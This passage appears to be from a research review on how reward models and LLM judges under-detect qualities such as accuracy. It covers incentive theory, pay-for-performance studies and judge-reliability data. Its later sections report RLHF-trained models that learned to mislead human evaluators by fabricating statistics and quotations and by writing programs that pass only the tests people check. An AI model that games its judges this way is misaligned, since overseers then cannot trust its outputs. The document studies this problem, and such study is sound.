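Wang and Huang's main proposition is that every uncovered quality gets less effort than it would under the ideal split (or no more, when some qualities get no effort), and that total value is lower as a result. At the ideal split, moving a little effort from one quality to another doesn't change true value. But the agent's drive is a larger fraction of true value for covered qualities than for uncovered ones, so the agent gains by moving effort toward the covered ones. They complete the proof by contradiction. If an uncovered quality received more than its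 ideal effort, all the others would have to as well, because the agent balances returns across qualities, and the total would exceed the budget.

Suppose an agent divides one unit of effort between two equally valued qualities, and the output of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. Half of the drive toward each quality has to come from the reward, but the reward covers only the first quality, at its true value. The drives are then 1 and 0.5, and the agent splits its effort 0.8 to 0.2, although an even split would be best. The first quality is 0.89 instead of 0.71, the second is 0.45 instead of 0.71, and their total is 1.34 instead of 1.41. The total is only 5% lower than with an even split, but the second quality is 37% lower.

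Wang and Huang divide the drive by the true value to get a distortion index, which a designer could estimate before deployment:

Dᵢ = λrᵢ/wᵢ + (1 − λ), with rᵢ = 0 for uncovered qualities.

When the budget is fixed, whether a quality gets too much or too little effort depends on how its index compares with the indices of the other qualities. Wang and Huang instead compare each index with 1, holding that qualities above 1 get too much effort and those below 1 too little. Their rule fails in the example, where the first quality has an index of 1 and the second 0.5, but the first gets too much effort. If the first quality's reward weight were 10% lower, its index would be 0.95, and it would still take 78% of the effort. Ranking qualities by index predicts which one gets more effort only if they are equally valuable, because effort follows the drive itself.

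Wang and Huang call their main proposition an "inevitability", which is too strong. They derive it from an evaluation having fewer dimensions than quality does, and they argue that a single overall score is the worst case because it compresses everything into one dimension. But true value in their model is also a single number, the weighted sum of all the qualities, so a judge that returned exactly this number would cause no distortion. The neglect of some qualities comes from a different assumption, that the reward gives them no weight.

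Most rubrics do give accuracy a weight, but the judge detects it poorly. The proposition does not apply to a rubric that covers every quality badly, because it requires at least one quality that the evaluation does not cover. The model can still handle this case if each reward weight is multiplied by J. If J is 0.9 for clarity and 0.2 for accuracy, and half of the drive comes from the reward, the drives are 0.95 and 0.6, and effort divides 0.71 to 0.29. This split is milder than the 0.8 to 0.2 for a quality that the judge does not detect at all. Multiplying accuracy's reward weight by 4.5 restores the even split, whereas no weight can do so when J is zero. However, a larger weight is not safe when the judge gives credit for the appearance of accuracy, since it also increases the reward for faking it.

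### Does training have a fixed budget?

The proposition compares the agent with an ideal one, not with the model before training, so an uncovered quality can get too little effort and still improve, for example if training makes the model more capable overall. In the example with square roots, suppose the model split its effort evenly before training and gives the neglected quality a fifth of its effort afterward. That quality falls from 0.71 to 0.45 if the budget remains at 1, but ends higher than it began if training increases the budget more than 2.5 times.

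Response length is the most plausible candidate. An answer with a strict word limit has to drop something to make room for a monitoring plan, and it may drop the explanation of the partial dose. But many training runs allow responses to grow, so the limit may not matter until late in training. Similarly, in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an agent that starts with unused resources can improve the rewarded attributes without reducing the others until those resources run out. Even so, allowing longer responses may not correct the balance between criteria. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) analyses a language model that maximises a reward within a computation budget. In that analysis, a larger budget scales up the qualities a designer can get from the language model but does not widen the choice of proportions between them.

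The penalty for drifting from the starting model can slow improvement in accuracy, but it doesn't make accuracy decline, provided clarity and accuracy are independent in the starting model's responses. The starting model has zero drift, so even under a hard cap, the whole allowance is available for improvement. If improving clarity uses most of it, accuracy improves less than it could have. Competition over words, however, can make accuracy decline, because the starting model's responses already use some of their words for accuracy, and training for clarity can replace them.

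Model capacity is the hardest of the three to judge. A network's finite number of parameters does not establish that learning to write clearly displaces medical knowledge. The two might instead rely on some of the same skills, as when working through a problem in steps makes an answer both more accurate and more complete. Wang and Huang accept that neglect shrinks when qualities improve together, but argue that some remains unless the qualities are perfectly correlated. That is true of neglect measured against the ideal, but with enough overlap, an uncovered quality would still improve on its starting level.

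Before training, a designer can check for a conflict by having a reference judge score many responses from the starting model to the same prompts. If clearer responses tend to be less accurate, and the correlation is stronger than the ratio of the effective weights allows, the selection formula predicts that accuracy will fall at first. The correlation can change as the policy changes, so the designer would need to repeat the check during training.

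### Field tests with doctors and teachers

Most tests of the multitask model on people compare work that a scheme rewards with work that it leaves out. They therefore provide more direct evidence about omitted qualities than about poorly detected ones.

The largest case is the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which from 2004 linked as much as a quarter of British family doctors' income to quality targets. In *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011) followed 653,500 patients at 148 English practices. They chose 23 activities that the scheme paid for and 19 that it did not, projected each activity's trend from the three years before the scheme was finalised, and compared the projections with what doctors did. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

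| Activities | First year of the scheme | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Paid measurement, such as recording blood pressure | +14.5 | +3.9 |
| Unpaid measurement | +0.3 | −5.6 |
| Paid prescribing | +4.3 | +2.9 |
| Unpaid prescribing | −0.9 | −1.7 |

The unpaid activities fell behind their trend, as the model predicts, but they did not get worse overall. Unpaid measurement rose by 6.3 points between the first and third years. Doctors recorded blood glucose for 46.0% of patients with high blood pressure in 2002–3 and 78.4% in 2006–7, below the 91.4% projected from the earlier trend. Some of the shortfall may come from the projections, which assumed a steep improvement that may have been impossible to sustain. By the third year, six of the 23 paid activities were also significantly below trend. There was no control group because the scheme started everywhere at once.

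Later changes to the scheme gave some indication of what happens when incentives weaken. Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, reviewed 30 studies, including some from after the health service withdrew payments. Three years after withdrawal, the median activity was 12.8 points below trend, and the median for complex tasks, such as screening the feet of diabetic patients, was 46.1 points below. For 14 sets of activities with data on both the introduction and withdrawal of payment, withdrawal removed 3.9 points at three years, more than the 1.4 points that payment had added. Part of the loss may reflect poorer record-keeping rather than poorer care. The review's figures for never-paid activities cover only the scheme's introduction, so they do not show whether doctors gave the freed effort to other patients, the benefit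 that Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is supposed to bring.

Chicago's schools are a closer parallel to a model that learns to satisfy its judge. From 1996–97, the city put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their students reached national norms in reading, and made students in three grades pass a reading and mathematics test to move up. In the first year, 71 elementary schools with over 45,000 students went on probation. *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002) compared the results with earlier trends in Chicago and with other large Midwestern cities. Scores on the city's test rose sharply, but scores on a state exam without these consequences did not rise comparably. In mathematics, students improved most on computation and number concepts, which the city's test emphasised, and little if at all on estimation, interpreting data and problems with several steps. Science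 and social studies scores kept rising, but significantly more slowly than reading and mathematics scores.

The state exam served as a reference judge. Its results suggest that much of the gain was specific to the rewarded test, but they do not show that students' other skills declined. Jacob also found that schools placed more students in special education, which took many of them out of the reported scores. That response is closer to exploiting the judge than to reallocating effort.

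*Can you get what you pay for?* (Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal, 2010) had the control group that the British study lacked. PacifiCare, an American health insurer, announced in 2002 that it would pay Californian medical groups a bonus for reaching the previous year's 75th percentile on any of five clinical measures. Five other insurers joined a second scheme a year later. Mullen and colleagues compared the Californian groups with PacifiCare's groups in the Pacific Northwest, where the insurer published the same kind of quality reports but paid no bonuses. Some rewarded measures improved, and the improvement was greater where the expected bonus was larger, but the researchers found neither a major improvement in quality nor a notable disruption of other care.

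Their model allows for both outcomes. A computerised reminder system can increase both rewarded and unrewarded screening, and an unrewarded measure improves if this shared benefit exceeds the loss from diverted attention. The absence of disruption could therefore mean that the tasks were complements, or that the bonuses were too small to change much. An average-sized group that met all five of PacifiCare's original targets would have earned $29,667 a year, whereas British practices received bonuses averaging $133,200.

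## Judge studies: which qualities people and language models detect reliably

If a criterion's effective weight depends on J, the claim about neglected qualities needs evidence that J differs between qualities in practice. Few studies report J. Most report how often a judge agrees with a person or with another judge, and agreement can be high even when the judge detects the quality poorly.

### What human raters notice

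In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), crowdworkers checked 900 texts for ten kinds of error, including refusals, repetition, irrelevance and false statements. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were reference texts from the datasets. Agreement between crowdworkers, measured with Gwet's AC1 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals. A rater can recognise a refusal from the text alone, but checking a fact takes outside knowledge or a search.

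The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less. Four kinds of error had no measurable effect, but each appeared in under 1% of the texts, too few to draw a conclusion. Factual errors may have had a low weight because raters missed false statements or did not mind them. A reward model trained on their scores would then learn to overlook false statements too. But random mistakes in labelling an error also pull its estimated weight toward zero, and factual errors had the least consistent labels, so raters may have penalised false statements more than the regression suggests.

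Raters also had trouble separating accuracy from other qualities. As an attention check, some texts appeared next to a prompt they did not answer. Raters marked these texts down over 97% of the time and correctly called them irrelevant. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although the wrong prompt does not make a text less accurate. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters' first impression of a response influences every later judgment. If so, their accuracy scores partly reflect relevance.

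Tone had a similar effect. In a second experiment, hidden instructions told the models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously and uncertainly. Because these instructions might change the true number of errors, the researchers checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive texts and smaller for cautious ones. By the researchers' count, the cautious texts contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, apparently because they were shorter and claimed less, but the crowdworkers thought they contained more. The researchers acknowledge that their own labels are not strictly unbiased. The result is still troubling for training, because a policy can easily change its tone and these raters would have rewarded it for sounding confident.

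Hosking and colleagues looked for signs that this had already happened. Across all the texts, assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68. At the same level of rated quality, Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B. The researchers call this evidence preliminary. It is weak because the two models differ in size, data and developer, Cohere had also tuned Command on preference scores, and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere.

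Later work mostly confirms that people without special training or tools are poor judges of accuracy. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared people with AI annotators that could use checking tools. The AI annotators agreed with the ground truth more often on long factual responses, perhaps because people tire and work under time limits. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked the errors in the same summaries. The overlap between their marks reached an F1 score of only 0.28 to 0.34, where 1 is a perfect match, even on the more favourable of two measures. Overlap between a person and a language model was lower, at 0.16 to 0.23.

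Crowdworkers also differ from experts on qualities other than accuracy. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that crowdworkers agreed with experts much less than two language-model judges did on a summary's coherence, relevance and consistency with its source. The crowdworkers' most common score was 4 on every criterion, while the experts' varied. On fluency, however, both the crowdworkers and the judges agreed with the experts less than chance would predict, even though fluency is visible on the surface of a text.

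There is also evidence that people can agree about facts. Annotators of Hindi texts in *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (2026) agreed on factuality at 0.78 and on fluency at 0.72. These are different coefficients, so which one is higher means little, but there is no sign of a large gap. The annotators could still have agreed on wrong answers, since people who share a false belief will accept the same false statement.

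### Stated criteria and overall verdicts

Early evidence suggested that language-model judges favour style even when their instructions list other criteria. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) asked judges to compare responses on correctness, completeness, safety, style and conciseness, and then to give an overall preference, without telling them how to combine the criteria. Across the models compared, the overall score correlated with style at 0.999, completeness at 0.96, correctness at 0.88, safety at 0.73 and conciseness at 0.11. These figures are averages over four judges, and the order of the criteria was similar for each judge.

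These correlations can't be read as weights, because each judge scored all the criteria together and one good impression could have raised several scores at once. In a more direct test, the researchers took the highest-scoring model's responses and damaged them in one way at a time. A sarcastic rewrite cut the model's score by 96% and a compressed one by 63%, but changing one important fact in every response cut it by only 13%. These changes differ in extent, since sarcasm affects every sentence and a single false fact leaves most of a response intact. Still, a reader who relied on the false fact would usually be worse off than one who had to put up with the sarcasm.

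The judges in that study are now old, but the problem persists in a different form. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports how well a judge's scores on separate criteria predict its overall verdict, allowing for any weights and for interactions between criteria. The scores explained 74% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts but only 10% in DeepSeek-R1-32B's. The rest comes from some mixture of random error and considerations the instructions did not mention.

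This kind of reweighting affects a judge that returns one overall rating, as in the implicit version that Gunjal and colleagues tested. When the designer instead adds up separate verdicts, the result depends on how well the judge detects each criterion.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, tested what judges detect by changing style and substance separately. They took 600 research ideas from machine-learning conference papers and had a language model write 15 versions of each. Some versions changed only the presentation, for example by making it wordy or overconfident. Others removed the supporting detail, added a logical flaw or added real content. Four general-purpose judges scored the version with more substance higher 50% of the time. They scored a strong idea in plain language above a weak one in persuasive language 55% of the time. Ties count as failures,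 so these results are not quite the same as guessing.

Judges varied widely around these averages. Without background literature, Qwen3.5-4B recognised the better substance 86% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B only 2%. The much larger Qwen3.5-27B did so 51% of the time, so size does not explain the differences. When OpenReviewer had literature from the field, rewording an idea barely changed its scores, but it also never scored the better substance higher. It gave nearly everything the same score, so a designer who tested only for style bias would have chosen it.

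Language models and people can also differ in which criteria they find hard to judge. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, studied 1,600 news summaries that eight people and 17 small open-weight models had each rated on four criteria. They predicted every rating from the summary's general quality, the rater's strictness and how severely the criterion was scored on average. Then, for people and models separately, they classed a summary as hard to judge on a criterion if the group's ratings differed from these predictions by more than that group's median difference.

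| Criterion | Hard for people | Hard for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the source | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

Of the four qualities, consistency is the closest to accuracy, and the models struggled with it most. The gap remained when the researchers kept only the expert raters and the models with at least 7 billion parameters. But this method measures how much ratings scatter, and scattered ratings can still be right on average. The two judges in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, agreed with experts on consistency far better than with crowdworkers, by 0.97 and 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A capable model looks like a better choice than crowdworkers for checking summaries against their sources.

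### When one verdict dominates

Safety covers several criteria, and judges agree on some much more than others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which six judges answered six yes/no questions about each of the same GPT-4o-mini responses. One set of 300 responses answered requests for professional advice or automated decisions, such as an estimate of someone's credit score, and another 56 answered requests involving violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. The table gives the English results. Krippendorff's alpha, like AC1, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

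| Criterion | Advice: same verdict | Advice: alpha | Violence and crime: same verdict | Violence and crime: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95.5% | 0.90 |
| Explains its decision | 77.1% | 0.54 | 77.2% | 0.52 |
| Is helpful | 90.1% | 0.19 | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| Is culturally sensitive | 85.4% | 0.19 | 53.8% | 0.03 |
| Gives warnings | 82.2% | 0.13 | 80.6% | 0.52 |
| Is safe | 73.8% | −0.04 | 92.0% | 0.60 |

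On helpfulness, the judges gave the same verdict about 90% of the time in both sets, yet alpha is 0.19 in one and 0.78 in the other. The difference comes from how often judges would agree by luck. Suppose two judges each pass 95% of responses at random, without reading them. They both pass a response 90.25% of the time and both fail it 0.25% of the time, so they agree on 90.5%. Chance-corrected coefficients remove this luck with the formula

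(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

The result for the two random judges is 0. The judges considered nearly all the advice responses helpful, so it was easy to agree about them. In the other set, helpful responses and refusals were both common, so judges had to tell them apart to agree.

By this standard, the judges agreed no better than chance on whether the advice was safe. They seem to have applied different definitions of safety. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give advice in regulated fields, while GPT-4o-mini gave every response the same verdict. Nobody labelled the responses by hand, so the study cannot show which judge was right. In a smaller check that covered only Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge detected appropriate content better than missing content. For instance,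 it passed a bare credit score estimate without flagging the missing disclaimer. A judge like this would reward a model for adding good material but seldom penalise it for leaving out a necessary warning.

A coefficient can also be misleadingly low when raters almost always agree. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had three law students check whether GPT-5.4's analyses of free speech cases contained each of four required steps. The students agreed 97% of the time, but the chance-corrected figure was only 0.14. Raina and colleagues attribute the low figure to almost every step being present, which made agreement by chance very likely. The same verdicts would score about 0.97 on AC1, which makes a smaller allowance for chance when one verdict dominates. The AC1 values of 0.64 to 0.94 that Hosking and colleagues found therefore cannot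 be compared directly with alphas and kappas from other studies.

Neither 0.14 nor 0.97 shows whether the students could spot a missing step. Their published averages imply only 13 verdicts of "missing" out of 720, and the three students never all gave that verdict on the same step. To estimate J, researchers need enough responses that fail the criterion and enough that meet it.

When a study has both, Cohen's kappa, another chance-corrected coefficient, can be used to estimate the theory's J. If the reference verdicts are correct and the judge passes the same share of responses as the reference, kappa equals J. The two are often close even when the shares differ somewhat. The accuracy judge in the earlier example has a J of 0.20, and its kappa would be 0.18 if 90% of the answers were accurate.

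Kappa does not show which way a judge errs, and this can vary widely. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models classify 600 question-and-answer pairs as accurate or not. The design of the judge rarely changed its overall accuracy, and they conclude that such judges are broadly trustworthy in aggregate. But more detailed instructions lowered leniency by 29 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56 points. Leniency could matter for training even when accuracy does not change, because in Rad and colleagues' runs, false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J.

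### What makes a criterion gradable

Some language-model judges agree with human graders about as often as the graders agree with each other. *SLR-Eval* (2026) tests whether AI agents can find and fix flaws in software design proposals. It uses 58 real proposals from projects such as Linux and Kubernetes, and 1,726 criteria drawn from the projects' expert reviews. Two human graders independently judged 28 responses on these criteria, giving 852 verdicts each. They agreed on 89.6% of the verdicts, with a kappa of 0.75. A single verdict from one of the three judge models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) agreed with a human grader's verdict 89.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.74. Where the two graders agreed, the majority of nine judge verdicts matched them 95.8% of the time.

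If the human verdicts are right, J is roughly 0.74, far above the 0.20 of the accuracy judge in the example. These criteria concern technical substance, which judges should miss if the simple version of the claim is true.

The way the researchers prepared the criteria explains much of this. In one Kubernetes proposal, two groups of jobs could each take half of the processors they needed and then wait for each other forever. A judge asked whether a response "identifies the important design flaws" would have to find this problem itself. The criteria instead state the problem that the experts found, and the judge only has to decide whether the response describes it. Each criterion covers a single point and states which near misses earn no credit. Two researchers checked all 1,709 draft criteria against the original discussions and changed or removed 412. Points that the experts never discussed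 earn neither credit nor penalty, so the judge does not have to decide whether an unfamiliar criticism is sound.

The agents' results support this explanation. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the judges, was also the best agent at finding and fixing the flaws, but it scored only 0.447 out of 1. It could recognise an expert's point in someone else's answer far more reliably than it could come up with the point itself. The criteria contained the expertise, as the bicarbonate rubric's criterion about the safe dose did.

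Agreement can be lower than this even when the criteria are specific. On the open-ended legal tasks of *LexRubric* (2026), a single judge, Qwen3.6-27B, agreed with legal experts on 79% of individual criteria, with an average kappa of 0.59. That kappa would correspond to a J of about 0.6, which is still enough to give a policy a useful signal.

How closely judges agree with people depends on the type of criterion, even when the judges, people and answers are the same. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five judges with three people on answers to questions about culture. On task quality, a fairly objective criterion, agreement between judges and people was 88% as high as agreement among the people. On two more subjective criteria, it was 58% and 66% as high.

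How hard "accuracy" is to judge therefore depends on what the judge can compare the response with. Comparing it with a reference answer is easiest. In *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction* (2026), a judge agreed with people on the accuracy of answers with a kappa of 0.94. The researchers had first removed the cases on which their two annotators disagreed, which were probably the hardest, so the true figure is likely to be lower. A reference answer helps only if the judge follows it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped correct references for ones that conflicted with what the judges had learned, and the judges often failed to grade by the reference they were given.

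Checking a claim against a source document is somewhat harder. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared several judges with two human annotators on whether sources supported a search system's claims. The judges agreed with the first annotator, whose labels were the stricter test, on 80% to 90% of claims. The sample had similar numbers of supported and unsupported claims, so this corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. On individual summary sentences, the best judge in *Averaging Bias* (2026) disagreed with manual labels 10% to 14% of the time, and the weakest up to 29%.

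Finding errors with nothing to compare against is much harder. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, planted mistakes modelled on printed newspaper corrections. GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of only 52% at identifying the incorrect words. A judge assessing the accuracy of a long answer from memory faces much the same task. Locating the exact words is harder than giving a yes/no verdict, so the score can't be converted into a J, but it suggests that such a judge would miss many errors.

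### Consistent judges that disagree with people

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had nine people and two small judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 responses from 0 to 100. The judges scored each response three times and gave the same score all three times for 97% and 92% of responses, respectively, but their correlations with the average human score were only 0.28 and 0.34. Human disagreement cannot explain these low correlations, because the nine people's scores correlated with one another at 0.97 on average. Both judges were too generous, by 23 and 10 points. The study illustrates the problem but is weaker evidence about current judges, because both judges are old models and the responses came from GPT-2, which is even older.

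Raina and colleagues found a similar pattern with much stronger judges. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro rated how thoroughly each legal analysis covered the required steps. The judges agreed with one another at 0.41, but their ratings correlated with the average rating from the three law students at only 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are "reliable but not a valid substitute for human evaluation".

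This conclusion is less secure than the one about the older judges, because agreement among the students was only 0.09. Treating that figure as a correlation, the formula for averaging verdicts gives the students' average score a reliability of 0.23. Even a perfect judge of thoroughness could correlate with that average at no more than about 0.48, the square root of 0.23. The best judge reached 0.33, not so far below that limit. The students and the judges also ranked the three prompts that produced the analyses in the same order. The low correlations could therefore come from noise in the students' scores, a mistake the judges share, or both.

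Shared mistakes also limit what a designer gains by adding more verdicts. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measured how strongly a model's errors correlated across repeated verdicts. For the Qwen3 models the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97. A majority vote over five verdicts from the smallest Qwen3 model was right 48% of the time, compared with 46% for a single verdict. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. Using stronger judges helped more than adding verdicts. The smallest Qwen3 model changed 32% of its verdicts when the two responses swapped places, while the MiniMax models changed 12% to 15%.

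Clearer instructions can likewise make judges agree without making them right. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) rewrote rubrics to remove ambiguity, using no human labels. Afterwards, the judges agreed more often with one another, but not with people. SLR-Eval also clarified its criteria, but checked each one against what the experts had said.

Inconsistent verdicts can be reasonable when two responses are almost equally good. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two older OpenAI models to compare the same pairs of responses 50 times, and an average of 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority. The responses in each pair were deliberately close in quality, and on average the judges scored them 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. A judge that always picked the same winner from such a pair might only be showing a consistent bias.

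### How well judges detect each quality

The table below lists the qualities roughly from best to worst detected. The coefficients are not interchangeable, and those from Vishnubhotla and colleagues measure agreement between judges, without a human reference.

| Quality | How well judges detect it | Who judged | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific point named in the criterion | Well | People and language models | *SLR-Eval*: kappa of 0.74 between judges and people, 0.75 between people. *LexRubric*: 0.59 |
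| Agreement with a reference answer | Well, if the judge follows the reference | Language model | *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction*: kappa of 0.94, without disputed cases |
| Refusal | Well where refusals are common | People and language models | Hosking and colleagues: AC1 of 0.94. Vishnubhotla and colleagues: alpha of 0.90 on violence and crime |
| Support from a source | Fairly well with strong judges | Language models | *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*: 80–90% agreement with one annotator. *Averaging Bias*: 86–90% for the best judge |
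| Presence of an explanation | Moderately | Language models | Vishnubhotla and colleagues: alpha of 0.52–0.54 |
| Fluency | Mixed | People and language models | *TRIDENT and SHAKTI*: 0.72 between people. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*: below chance against experts |
| Scientific substance | From very poorly to well, depending on the judge | Language models | Ji and colleagues: 2% to 86% of better versions recognised without background literature |
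| Factual accuracy with nothing to check against | Often poorly, especially in assertive text | People and language models | Hosking and colleagues: AC1 of 0.64 and missed errors. Iwamoto and colleagues: F1 of 52%. Against this, *TRIDENT and SHAKTI*: 0.78 between people |
| Warnings | Poorly for advice, moderately for violence and crime | Language models | Vishnubhotla and colleagues: alpha of 0.13 and 0.52 |
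| Cultural sensitivity | Poorly | Language models | Vishnubhotla and colleagues: alpha of 0.03–0.19 |
| Safety of professional advice | No better than chance | Language models | Vishnubhotla and colleagues: alpha of −0.04 |

Judges clearly detect some qualities more reliably than others. They do well when the criterion or an accompanying document specifies what to look for, and badly when they have to supply missing knowledge, notice an omission or decide for themselves what a word such as "safe" means. These differences do not divide neatly into easy matters of style and hard matters of substance.

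These studies alone cannot show what training will do, because they score a fixed set of responses, while training changes the responses and may make them harder to judge reliably. In *Autorubric* (2026), two judges agreed with a kappa of 0.65 on the answers of the weakest of three research systems and 0.40 on those of the strongest. On the most important criteria for the strongest system, kappa was 0.31. Part of the drop may come from the strongest system meeting most of the criteria, which raises the agreement expected by chance and so lowers kappa. *BenGER* (2026) found a similar decline in the grading of German legal problems. Its judge's scores for the correctness of the result correlated with human scores at 0.76 for solutions written by people and 0.62 for those written by language models.

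## Observation: models trained on human preferences and released chatbots

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's answers harder to judge. They had people assess the model's answers on two tasks with known correct results, before and after training.

In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, the model wrote a Python program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, so they had no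 reason to prefer a persuasive wrong answer.

The training reward came from reward models and program tests, not from these evaluators. For question answering, Wen and colleagues trained the policy separately on two reward models. One was trained on people's assessments of arguments on this task. The other, more general one was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses and pick the better one. For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest of a problem's tests, because the students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average.

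| Training run | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any run. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which restates the result to support its own theory, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model. With 250 questions, a drop that small could easily be due to chance. This is the outcome described earlier as imitation, in which responses look better to the judge but their true quality doesn't change.

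The error rates also give a rough value for J on question answering. The model was right about half the time, and when half of the answers are correct, J equals 1 minus twice the error rate. By this estimate, the evaluators' J fell from 0.18 to 0.04 with the general reward model, and from 0.14 to −0.17 with the task-specific one, which is worse than chance.

Wen and colleagues found that, on questions, the trained models did this by inventing statistics and quotations that evaluators found convincing and by keeping their arguments consistent. The untrained model's fabrications were sometimes nonsense, and it could begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. In one programming example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first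 test. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, so the evaluators had to rely more on their own tests.

The programming reward had no false negatives, because a correct program always passes the two easiest tests. Its J was therefore positive, so random errors would only have slowed learning. But the policy could cause this reward's errors by writing programs that handle simple inputs and fail on the rest.

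To check whether the flawed rewards were the cause, Wen and colleagues trained the same starting models on true correctness and had people assess the answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and the false-positive rate increased much less than in the main runs. Since the models could improve at both tasks, difficulty alone doesn't explain why correctness stalled in the main runs. Approval rose only slightly or fell. For question answering, this was partly because the true reward covered only the choice of answer, so the arguments stayed unconvincing and many evaluators marked themselves unsure, which counted as disapproval.

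### The failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious problems in the code for the question-answering runs. The reward models received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the passage, so they could not directly check which answer was right. The policy received only the beginning of the passage. GPT-4o compared the shortened passages with the originals and classified 86% to 88% of them as lacking the information needed to answer. In the replication, the trained policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

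Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the general reward model, giving both the reward model and the policy the full passages. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy now rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model and the reasoning but withheld the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

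Wen and colleagues defend the setup as realistic in a reply printed with another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that many developers shorten long inputs to save computation, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates a person without time to read it. Even if they are right, the question-answering runs show what happens when a judge can barely detect accuracy and the policy can seldom find the right answer, but not how common that situation is in ordinary RLHF.

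The replication does not identify the cause either. It restored the full passage to both the judge and the policy, so accuracy may have improved because the judge could now recognise correct answers, because the policy could now find them, or both. Giving the full passage only to the policy would separate poor detection by the judge from difficulty for the policy. Chandna and colleagues also did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the model given the full passage would still mislead evaluators when it is wrong.

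The programming result holds up better. The experiment cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect. The main weakness is the small sample of ten students. Nine of them made more errors after the model was trained, with a p-value of 0.049, barely below the usual threshold for significance.

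### How much of the reward was length

Length is easier to track than persuasiveness because a program can count it. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with RLHF on three sets of preferences to find out how much of the increase in reward came from longer responses. They grouped responses by length into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each band before and after training. If training only made responses longer, the average reward within a band would not change.

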